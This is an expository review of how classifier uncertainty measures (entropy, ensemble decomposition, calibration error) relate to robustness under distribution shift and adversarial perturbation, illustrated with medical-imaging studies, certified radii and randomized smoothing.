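# Combining measures of model uncertainty with measures of robustness to distribution shift and adversarial input

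## What uncertainty measures and robustness measures each report

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam. Researchers have developed two kinds of measure to help users judge how far to trust its predictions. An uncertainty measure estimates how likely a single prediction is to be wrong. A robustness measure measures how much the input, the data or the model itself can change before the prediction or the model's accuracy fails. The two can conflict on the same prediction, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

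Moving a diagnostic model to a new hospital is a typical case of distribution shift. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a test of a neural network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and run unchanged on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. One measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with a given finding above a random X-ray without it. Averaged over eight findings, the AUROC fell only from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. But the model reports a finding only when its score exceeds a cut-off, and the cut-offs tuned at the NIH did not work well at Stanford. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the network detected 42% of cases at the NIH but only one of 121 (0.8%) at Stanford.

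A radiologist who sees one of these outputs must either act on the prediction or defer it, which means handing the case to a person or another process. Average performance is little help with that decision. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) points out that someone using a model with 99% accuracy still wants to know whether the current prediction is among the 1% that are wrong.

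The simplest deferral policy defers every case whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Another option is to train a model to choose which cases to defer. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two on medical images, and thresholds worked better on images like those in training. Accuracy on the remaining cases kept rising as more were deferred, while the two learned policies began to get worse at about 15% and 40% deferral. Thresholds also helped in Hanoi, where 57% of the network's positive findings were false alarms. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half that scored furthest above the cut-off, the figure fell to 42%, though the remaining findings would still need checking.

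### Uncertainty from one model's probabilities

Most classifiers give each class a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one, and predict the class with the highest. That highest probability is the model's confidence. With the probabilities in descending order as p₁, p₂ and so on, three common measures, all of which appear in Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, need nothing else:

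- **One minus the top probability**, 1 − p₁. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, this would be the chance of an error.
- **The margin**, p₁ − p₂. This one runs the other way: a high margin means a certain prediction.
- **Entropy**, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. With two classes the maximum is 1 bit.

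With two classes, all three measures put predictions in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters. With more classes the order can differ, partly because the margin depends only on the two highest probabilities, while entropy depends on all of them. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one patient, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. One minus the top probability is 0.4 for both. The second prediction has a larger margin (0.4 against 0.3), which makes it look safer, but also a higher entropy (1.37 bits against 1.30), which makes it look riskier.

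### Splitting uncertainty with an ensemble

A model can split probability evenly between outcomes for two different reasons. The task may be random, as when patients with identical X-rays have different diseases; this is aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have learned the wrong probabilities; uncertainty from not knowing the right model is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that entropy alone cannot separate the two. A single model cannot separate them either, because its probabilities are treated as exact, which makes its epistemic uncertainty zero by construction (*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021).

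The usual remedy is to train several models and see how far they disagree. The models might each learn from a different random resampling of the training data, or from the same data with a different random start. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the now standard way to split the result, and they wanted it for making decisions. For M models with predictions p₁ to p_M (each now a full list of class probabilities) and average prediction p̄:

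- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ), the average of the models' own entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Many papers call the last quantity mutual information.

If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5/0.5. The entropy of that average is the total uncertainty, 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so aleatoric uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both models instead give 0.5/0.5, total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

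Either pair would be a good reason to defer. If the models contradict each other, a better model or more training data might settle the question, but if they agree that the X-ray is inconclusive, the patient probably needs another kind of test.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear whether the two parts really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that the aleatoric figure is unreliable whenever there is epistemic uncertainty, because it averages over models that may be wrong. The example above supports their objection, since the true probability cannot be both 0.9 and 0.1. At least one model is therefore badly off, and the aleatoric figure of 0.47 is an average that includes its estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and call the split a modelling convention.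 The same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on which inputs the model receives. If age matters but is missing from the records, for example, its effect looks like chance.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) showed that in an ensemble of N models, the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty cannot vary freely once the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for an ensemble of five. When the models are very confident, the epistemic part has to be the smaller one. In the paper's experiments on small image datasets, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% as the networks grew. A low epistemic figure from a few large, confident networks is therefore partly an artefact of the formula and does not prove that epistemic uncertainty is actually low.

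*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only a richer kind of data can remove. It disputes the definition, often found in textbooks, of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. The hospital case suggests why the distinction matters, since another hundred thousand NIH X-rays would do little to reduce uncertainty about how the model behaves at Stanford. Detavernier and De Bock say more generally that reducing that uncertainty takes labelled data from the new setting.

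### Calibration

All these measures are computed from the model's probabilities, so it matters whether those probabilities are reliable. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8.

The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. In the notation of *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), this is

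ECE = Σ P(B) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|

with the sum running over the bins B. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have 0.70 for both, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though their error rates were lower. It also found that temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted constant, often removed most of the miscalibration. But this kind of correction becomes less reliable as the data in use differ more from the data used to fit it.

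In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell benign from malignant nodules, calibrated each, and sent any image with high mutual information to a radiologist. For the remaining images, the system suggested no biopsy when the average probability of malignancy was low, recommended one when it was high, and sent those in between to the radiologist. The ECE was 0.014 on held-out images from the original dataset. On a second dataset, without refitting, it was 0.19, and the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79. The policy deferred 84% of the images in the second dataset, compared with 31% in the original, though some of that increase comes from a stricter mutual-information threshold in the second test. One could call this a safe failure, since most doubtful cases did reach a radiologist,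 but the system gave a biopsy recommendation either way for only 16% of the images.

ECE has flaws even on familiar data. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that sampling noise makes the usual estimate come out above zero for a perfectly calibrated model. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can hide opposite errors within a bin. For example, if half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 70% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. A model that gives every patient the same probability of disease, equal to the disease's frequency, has no calibration error but cannot tell one patient from another.

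### Shift, attack and the robustness radius

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model may be used at a new hospital with different patients and scanners, or be given black-and-white photographs after training on colour ones. The obvious robustness measure is accuracy on shifted data. For a skin-cancer model in the paper *NeuroPlast*, accuracy fell from 81.7% on images from Vienna, where its training data came from, to 65.2% on images from Barcelona. The share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%, so even a large drop in overall accuracy can understate the harm.

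A figure like this depends on the new test set as much as on the model. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their network on images from Hanoi, its average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because radiologists had labelled those images by consensus, while the NIH labels came from automatic readings of reports. Measuring the shift itself, by comparing new inputs with old ones, does not help much either. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) did this for 20 batches of images from outside sites and concluded that a detected shift indicates that "something has changed" but does not reliably predict whether performance will suffer.

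An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines accuracy under attack as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. A typical rule for small images lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The leading model on the RobustBench list in 2021 classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and 67% under attack. The 67% is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might make the model misclassify more images. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, which are often far below the true accuracy under attack. Tests on blurred or noisy images are less demanding, because they average over kinds of damage instead of searching for the worst one.

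The robustness radius of an input is the size of the smallest change to it that alters the model's prediction. Accuracy under attack at size ε is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and whose radius is larger than ε.

A prediction can have a large robustness radius and still be wrong. Suppose a model flags any nodule wider than 10 mm as malignant. A 14 mm nodule has a radius of 4 mm, so measurement errors under 4 mm won't change the result. But if half of all 14 mm nodules are benign, the flag is wrong half the time at that size. If instead the risk of malignancy jumped from 5% to 95% at 10 mm, a flag at 10.1 mm would very likely be right, but measuring the nodule 0.1 mm smaller would remove it.

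The radius describes robustness to changes in the input while the model stays fixed. Detavernier and De Bock's "robustness quantification" instead keeps the input fixed and varies the model. It mixes a growing share of other distributions into the learned one until some mixture favours a different class, which shows how wrong the learned probabilities could be before the prediction changes. This tolerance to model error is appealing under shift because it can be computed without knowing what the new hospital's data look like. An uncertainty measure, by contrast, tries to estimate how much uncertainty there is, which is very hard without labelled data from the new hospital. However, the user still doesn't know whether the model's actual error is within the tolerance.

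### Scores for a prediction and scores for a model

Much of the confusion about combining these measures comes from losing track of what each number is attached to.

| Measure | Attached to | Needs correct answers? | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability, entropy | one prediction | no | low |
| Margin | one prediction | no | high |
| Ensemble total, aleatoric, epistemic | one prediction | no | low |
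| Robustness radius | one prediction | no | high |
| Tolerance to model error | one prediction | no | high |
| Expected calibration error | a model on a test set | yes | low |
| Accuracy on shifted data | a model on a test set | yes | high |
| Accuracy under attack | a model on a test set, for one size of attack | yes | high |

Scores for individual predictions can be averaged or counted to give a score for the model, but the individual scores cannot be recovered from that result. For example, an accuracy under attack of 67% does not show which third of the images fail, so it cannot help in judging a particular image.

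The same mistake can happen with findings. Croce and colleagues report that models built to withstand attacks tend to be underconfident, which makes their calibration worse. This finding compares models, so it doesn't show whether the least confident predictions within one such model are also the easiest to overturn. They could be, even if every robust model were badly calibrated.

Researchers also grade the uncertainty measures, for instance with accuracy-rejection curves, which plot accuracy on the remaining predictions as the most uncertain ones are removed. Chapagai and colleagues checked how often a correct positive finding had a higher confidence score than a false one, and got between 0.61 and 0.69 across their models and hospitals, where 0.5 is chance. Such a grade applies to a specific combination of measure, model and test set, and computing it requires correct answers. The radiologist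 deciding about one patient has only the scores that can be computed without correct answers, and someone must label some of the new hospital's cases to check whether those scores still work there.

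## When high confidence implies a stable prediction

For some models, high confidence guarantees a large robustness radius, though how large depends on how fast the model's scores change with the input. This is useful because a model can report its confidence with every prediction, while measuring the radius requires an attack or a proof for each input. The guarantee is only that the prediction stays the same within the radius, so the prediction may still be wrong.

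### From confidence to a radius

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each one and divides by the sum of the results. The gap between the top two logits is therefore ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two classes. If there are only two classes and the classifier predicts one with 95% confidence, the gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

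The prediction flips only if another class catches up, so the gap has to shrink to zero first. Suppose the gap changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. After a change of size d, the gap is still at least gap − L × d, which is positive as long as d is smaller than gap/L. So

robustness radius ≥ gap / L

With L = 1, 95% confidence guarantees a radius of at least 2.94, but with L = 100 it guarantees only 0.029. For images, researchers often measure the change as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. By this measure, a change of 2.94 can move 1,000 pixel values by about 24 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale, while a change of 0.029 can move a single pixel value by seven or eight steps.

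With more than two classes, L has to limit how fast the gap in log-probability between the predicted class and every other class can change, and confidence alone no longer determines the guaranteed radius. Both patients in the earlier example had a top diagnosis with a probability of 0.6. The second most likely diagnosis had a probability of 0.3 for the first patient and 0.2 for the second, so the gaps are 0.69 and 1.10, and the second patient's guaranteed radius is more than 50% larger.

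L is hard to find. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) computed a limit for each layer of a network and combined these limits, mostly by multiplication. (Their main formula is gap/(√2 × L), because their L limits how far the whole list of logits can move, and one logit can rise while another falls.) For a network with ordinary training, the resulting L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. An L that is 40 times too large makes the guaranteed radius 40 times too small. A tiny gap/L is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is fragile, since the true radius may be much larger.

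### Changing one without the other

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant T, changes confidence without changing the guaranteed radius. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scaling divides both the gap and L by T, so gap/L stays the same. For the prediction with a gap of 2.94 and L = 1, T = 3 lowers confidence from 95% to 73% and T = 0.5 raises it to 99.7%, while the radius stays at 2.94.

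The true radius doesn't change either. Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest for any input, so the same input changes flip the prediction as before. By choosing T, one can give a two-class prediction any confidence between 50% and 100% without changing its radius. A confidence of 95% therefore gives no information about the radius unless one also knows L.

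This argument applies to the level of confidence, not to how predictions rank by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling preserves that ranking, so if a model's most confident predictions were the hardest to overturn before scaling, they still are afterwards.

A model can just as easily be stable without being accurate. Suppose that 60% of cases belong to class A and 40% to class B, at random and independently of the input. A model that always answers A has an infinite radius, because no change to the input can flip its prediction, but it is wrong 40% of the time. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks to have radii of at least a chosen size, and noted that if this size is extremely large, the best solution is a constant prediction.

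A prediction can therefore be certain or uncertain, and either kind can be stable or unstable. The model that flags any nodule wider than 10 mm as malignant can illustrate all four combinations if we vary the share of wide nodules that are malignant and assume that the model's confidence equals that share.

| | Stable: a 25 mm nodule | Fragile: a 10.1 mm nodule |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain:** 95% of nodules over 10 mm are malignant | The flag is probably right, and only a 15 mm measurement error would remove it. | The flag is probably right, but a 0.1 mm error would remove it. |
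| **Uncertain:** 55% of nodules over 10 mm are malignant | The flag is wrong 45% of the time, and measuring again won't help. | The flag is wrong 45% of the time, and a 0.1 mm error would remove it. |

A second measurement is therefore worth having for the 10.1 mm nodules, but the uncertain 25 mm nodule needs a different kind of test.

Real networks differ in the same way. Chiron and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked them with image changes of up to 0.5 in size. Some had a cap on L. Another learned from attacked versions of its training images, a method called adversarial training. The paper reports each network's accuracy and its signed calibration error, which is average confidence minus accuracy, so adding the two gives the average confidence.

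| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| L capped at 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| L capped at 128 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 94.6% | 61.9% |

The networks' average confidence was a poor guide to their robustness. The ordinary network was the most confident, but almost none of its correct predictions stayed correct under attack. With L capped at 1, average confidence was only 40%, but three quarters of the correct predictions stayed correct. The network with adversarial training and the one with L capped at 128 had nearly the same average confidence, yet the adversarially trained network got almost twice as many images right under attack.

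The network with L = 1 has low confidence partly because L limits how fast the gap can change. Suppose two images from different classes are 2 units apart, and the gap can change by at most 1 per unit. If a model classifies both correctly with equal confidence, the gap must go from +g at one image to −g at the other, so g can be at most 1. That limits confidence to 73%, even if both labels are unambiguous.

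### Votes under random noise

Because the computed L is so loose for ordinary networks, another approach is to build a classifier whose slope is known in advance. Randomized smoothing does this by making many copies of the input, adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and classifying each copy with an ordinary network. The prediction is the most common result.

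Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the prediction cannot change within

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a share of 0.95 it equals 1.645, so with σ = 0.25 the guaranteed radius is 0.41. For a share of 0.6, the radius would be only 0.06.

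The proof bounds how many votes an attacker could take away from the winning class. Moving the input by d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The worst network for the defender divides the two classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that case, a winning class that starts with a share p of the votes keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.25, a move of 0.25 leaves at least 74% of the votes, and the guaranteed share doesn't fall to 50% until the move reaches 0.41.

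This is another form of the gap/L bound. With Φ⁻¹(p) as the score, the noise limits the slope to 1/σ, which is 4 here, so the radius is 1.645/4 = 0.41. The result needs no assumptions about the network, and no larger radius can be proved from the vote share alone.

In practice one can only estimate the share. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious lower estimate, which kept the chance of a false guarantee to at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, this took 110 seconds per image on the hardware they used. The noise also lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the images, including 49% with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, radii of 3 could be guaranteed, but for only 12% of images, and overall accuracy fell to 44%.

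The vote share is calculated without using the correct answer, so a share of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of being right. On the task with random 60/40 labels, the model that always answers A has a vote share of 1 but is wrong 40% of the time. The share also depends on σ, which the user chooses. Increasing σ may reduce the winning share for an image from 0.95 to 0.7 without changing the prediction or the true label. As with any confidence score, one could use labelled images to check how often predictions with a given vote share are right, but this calibration is a separate step that the theorem does not provide.

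The guarantee also allows the model's confidence to change within the radius. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to smoothing in *CalCErt*, and instead apply the slope argument to confidence itself. For each confidence bin, they add the calibration error on clean images, an allowance for sampling noise, and L × R, where L now limits how fast confidence changes and R is the largest change an attacker can make to an image. The sum is meant to be an upper limit on the bin's calibration error under attack.

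On medical image datasets without a known shift, with R = 0.1, the limit held for 90% to 99% of bins, depending on the network and the attack. But it was usually 0.3 to 0.6 away from the actual error, on a scale that goes up to 1, so a bin with an actual error of 0.05 could easily get a limit of 0.4. On three datasets with a shift between the images used to compute the limit and the test images, the limit held for only 23% to 57% of bins for one of the networks. The method estimates L from the slope at the image itself, and the slope may be steeper nearby, so the limit is closer to a good estimate than to a proof.

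### Whether easily attacked inputs are badly calibrated

Confidence and radius can vary independently, but they might still be correlated in the networks people actually train. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. For networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, they used an attack to find a small change to each test image that would flip the prediction. They sorted the images by the size of that change, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared accuracy with average confidence in each group.

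Both accuracy and confidence rose with the size of the change needed, so within one network, confidence gave some information about the radius. But confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack. For the images that were hardest to attack, the calibration error was close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. The easily attacked images also got less consistent predictions when the researchers trained the same network several times from different random starts.

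The grouping can't show whether the radius helps identify errors that confidence misses, because the easily attacked images also had lower confidence. A network might be less accurate than its confidence implies on all low-confidence predictions, whatever their radii. A test would need to compare predictions with the same confidence but different radii.

The second half of the paper gives somewhat better evidence that the radius is useful. Qin and colleagues softened the training labels, for example from "100% cat" to "90% cat", adjusting the amount separately for each of the ten groups. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, this reduced the expected calibration error from 16.7% to 6.4%. The same method with a single group for all images reduced it only to 9.6%. Grouping the training images by confidence would not have worked, because a network often ends up almost 100% confident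 about all the images it has trained on, whereas the radius still differed between them. However, an ensemble of five ordinary networks did about as well on CIFAR-10 (6.5%) and better on corrupted ImageNet images, without needing any attacks.

### Calibration after adversarial training

Results are inconsistent on whether adversarial training, which makes images harder to attack, also improves calibration. An improvement would be expected if easily attacked images are the badly calibrated ones. In the benchmark by Croce and colleagues, robust models tended to be underconfident, and calibration error on CIFAR-10 averaged 21% for models built to withstand small changes to every pixel, compared with 4% for a standard model. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) presented the same tendency more favourably, finding that robust models were less overconfident than others and that their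 confidence helped to reject wrong predictions on both clean and attacked images.

More recent studies do not find a consistent relationship between robustness to attack and calibration. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models and found no significant correlation between the two. In 11 pairs of models that differed in adversarial training, the average calibration error was 0.0068 with it and 0.0056 without it, a difference too uncertain to rely on. Hesse and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have contradicted each other because they used fewer and older models. The adversarially trained network from Chiron and colleagues in the table above was overconfident, with an average confidence of 94.6% and an accuracy of 87.0%.

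The kind of attack used in training may explain some of this. Croce and colleagues found that models trained against attacks with a limit on the total size of the change, rather than on the change to each pixel, could be better calibrated than standard models. But Chiron and colleagues' network also faced attacks with a limit on total size, and it was calibrated worse than their ordinary network. So a user cannot infer from a model's robustness whether its confidence is too high or too low.

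The direction may not matter much, since temperature scaling can correct for either one without changing any radius. Croce and colleagues report that temperature scaling greatly narrowed the gap between robust and standard models but didn't close it.

For deferral, it matters more whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than correct ones, and rescaling the logits does little to improve this. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares six existing adversarial training methods under the same conditions. Its main score is the percentage of cases that a system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all deferral thresholds, so lower is better. In one set of runs, a newer method raised accuracy under attack to 55.9%, from 52.1% with basic adversarial training. Fewer errors should have clearly improved the score, but it only went from 12.20 to 12.14,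 so the uncertainty measure must have become worse at picking out the remaining errors. On clean images, the newer method was slightly less accurate and scored 4.73, compared with 3.09 for basic adversarial training.

But the two properties can improve together. Sournac and colleagues also trained networks to output an amount of evidence for each class and to keep those amounts similar between clean and attacked images. Averaged over both kinds of image, accuracy rose from 70.3% for the best earlier method to 71.8%, and the score fell from 7.68 to 6.52. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports similar improvements in both for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) look for altered inputs that expose underconfidence and train on them alongside the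 usual adversarial ones.

Good calibration on ordinary inputs does not protect a model against attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested language models that state their confidence in words or numbers, and one method that greatly reduced their overconfidence also made them more vulnerable. Adversarial training may not protect calibration either. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), attacks aimed at a model's entropy exposed weak calibration in an adversarially trained network that seemed robust under standard attacks.

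Networks trained with LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, can be well calibrated and still differ in accuracy and robustness. After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network and divides the cap on L by T. An overconfident network therefore gets a tighter cap and an underconfident one a looser cap, until no correction is needed. On CIFAR-10 the cap settled at about 35, with a calibration error of 0.8% and an accuracy of 86.6% on ordinary images and 43.3% under attack. A version trained to produce larger gaps had a calibration error of 1.2% and an accuracy of 76.9% on ordinary images and 53.0% under attack. Both networks are well calibrated, so the choice between them depends on whether about ten points of accuracy on ordinary images matter more than about ten points under attack.

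## How uncertainty estimates behave under shifted and attacked inputs

Uncertainty estimates depend on what a model learned in training, so they are least reliable on inputs unlike the training data. The model also makes the most mistakes on these inputs, and users most need a warning there. The estimates often remain somewhat useful under distribution shift, because errors still tend to be more common on inputs with high estimated uncertainty. However, an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that make the estimates misleading.

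### Identical inputs, different labels

Suppose two hospitals install the same model, which flags lung nodules as malignant. Any given scan is equally likely to appear at either hospital. At the first, 90% of the flagged nodules are malignant. At the second, only 30% are, because a common local infection leaves harmless nodules that look the same as malignant ones.

An uncertainty measure takes a scan and a model and returns a number. The scans and the model are the same at both hospitals, so the numbers are the same too. If the model flags these nodules with 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated at the first hospital and 60 points overconfident at the second. A confidence of 60% would be 30 points off at both, and any other value would be further off at one of them. In general, if a model has accuracy a on one population and b on another with identical inputs, any estimate of its accuracy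 is off by at least |a − b|/2 on one of the two.

This holds for every measure that uses only the input and the model, including ensemble disagreement, the robustness radius and tolerance to model error. A bigger ensemble doesn't help. The ranking of cases by uncertainty can fail as completely as the uncertainty values. If a two-class model is applied to a population in which every label is reversed, its correct predictions and its errors trade places. If a random wrong prediction used to have higher uncertainty than a random correct one 85% of the time, it now does so 15% of the time.

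The argument proves that no such measure can be reliable under every possible shift, but a measure may still work under a particular one. Fully reversed labels are rare, and often only the mix of inputs changes, as when a hospital has older patients or a noisier scanner. The members of an ensemble may then disagree more on the unfamiliar scans, which would be a useful warning. But the hospital cannot tell from the scans alone whether the labels have changed as well. It needs some labelled cases of its own to find out, and without them it has to assume something about the shift.

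### Wrong levels and wrong order

Distribution shift can make confidence too high or too low on all predictions, or it can make confidence rank predictions incorrectly from most to least reliable. The difference matters a great deal for deferral, and calibration error doesn't capture it.

Suppose a model makes half its predictions with 90% confidence and half with 60%, and is calibrated at the hospital that trained it. The table compares its results there with those at two other hospitals. The error-ranking AUROC is the chance that a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random correct one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means uncertainty is no better than chance at finding errors.

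| | Accuracy at 90% confidence | Accuracy at 60% confidence | Overall accuracy | Calibration error | Error-ranking AUROC | Accuracy after deferring the less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0 | 0.70 | 90% |
| Hospital A | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Hospital B | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 45% |

Hospitals A and B have the same accuracy and the same calibration error, but deferral helps only at A. A's confidence scores still mostly rank predictions correctly, but they are too high. With some labelled cases, A could correct them by lowering every score by 30 points. Until it does, anyone who accepts predictions at 90% confidence will expect 10% of them to be wrong, when 40% are. At B, high-confidence and low-confidence predictions are equally accurate, so no rescaling of confidence will make deferral useful. B needs a different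 uncertainty measure or a different model.

### Benchmarks under shift

In a 2019 benchmark that later papers still cite, Ovadia and colleagues compared several uncertainty methods on shifted data. These included ensembles and dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark as evidence that corrections fitted after training, such as temperature scaling, perform poorly under shift. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) cites it as evidence that ensembles are better calibrated than single models. Even so, Sadib and colleagues' thyroid system, which used an ensemble of calibrated networks, was poorly calibrated on a second dataset.

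Some overconfidence develops during training, before any shift. Xie and colleagues tracked networks during training and found that calibration error reached its minimum early and then grew, while accuracy improved only slightly. For one network on CIFAR-10, calibration error was lowest after 60 of 200 passes through the data. The network then gradually became almost as confident about the images it had been unsure of as it was about the rest. The same happened when they fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice questions. Such a network rarely assigns low confidence, which can't help it handle unusual inputs, although this part of their work doesn't test that.

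Maganti provides some of the most useful recent numbers on order. The task was segmentation, labelling each pixel in a photograph of the retina as blood vessel or background. Segmentation is usually scored with Dice, which is twice the number of vessel pixels on which the model and an expert agree, divided by the sum of the numbers of vessel pixels each marked. Full agreement gives 1. Maganti trained the model on one small dataset and then degraded the test images. The mild version added light noise and a slight blur. The strong version added heavier noise and blur and cut the resolution to a quarter.

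| Test images | Dice | Error-ranking AUROC | Reduction in error rate from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild shift | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong shift | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Maganti stresses that under strong shift the segmentation's Dice score fell by 75%, while the score for ranking pixels by uncertainty fell by only 14%. The 14% figure understates the ranking's decline, because a random ranking scores 0.5, not 0. The ranking's margin above 0.5 shrank by 42%, which is still a smaller loss than the segmentation's.

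The last column is more worrying because, under mild shift, deferring the most uncertain pixels in each image hardly helped, even though the ranking was about as good as under strong shift. AUROC measures the ranking of all pixels, whereas the benefit of deferral depends on how many errors are among the most uncertain ones, so AUROC is only a rough guide to that benefit. No rule that defers the most uncertain pixels can catch errors that the model makes confidently. Maganti's example is a thin vessel that the model confidently labels as background, and blur probably creates more of these errors.

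A more natural shift did far less damage. On two other retinal datasets, taken with different cameras and in one case from children, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.727, while the error-ranking AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.846 on one and 0.835 on the other. These drops in AUROC could easily be noise, since it ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 when Maganti retrained the model on different parts of the original data. Most errors were at the edges of vessels, where the model was already uncertain. Maganti concludes that the uncertainty signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data, where it matters most. The two datasets show that the signal can remain reliable on images from a different hospital, but it was not reliable on the blurred images, which are also unfamiliar data.

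For deployment, Maganti proposes labelling a small sample of the new images and computing the error-ranking AUROC on it. If the result is below about 0.70, the system should stop deferring pixel by pixel and flag whole images for review, because a signal too noisy to sort pixels may still be good enough to sort images. Averaging over an image removes some of the noise.

This is a sensible kind of rule, and it is consistent with the identical-inputs argument because it requires labels. But little evidence supports the exact threshold of 0.70, which falls between one unshifted result (0.765) and two shifted ones (about 0.65). The paper doesn't report how well flagging whole images worked on the degraded photographs. Given how much the AUROC varied between retrained models, a small sample could also put the measured AUROC on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

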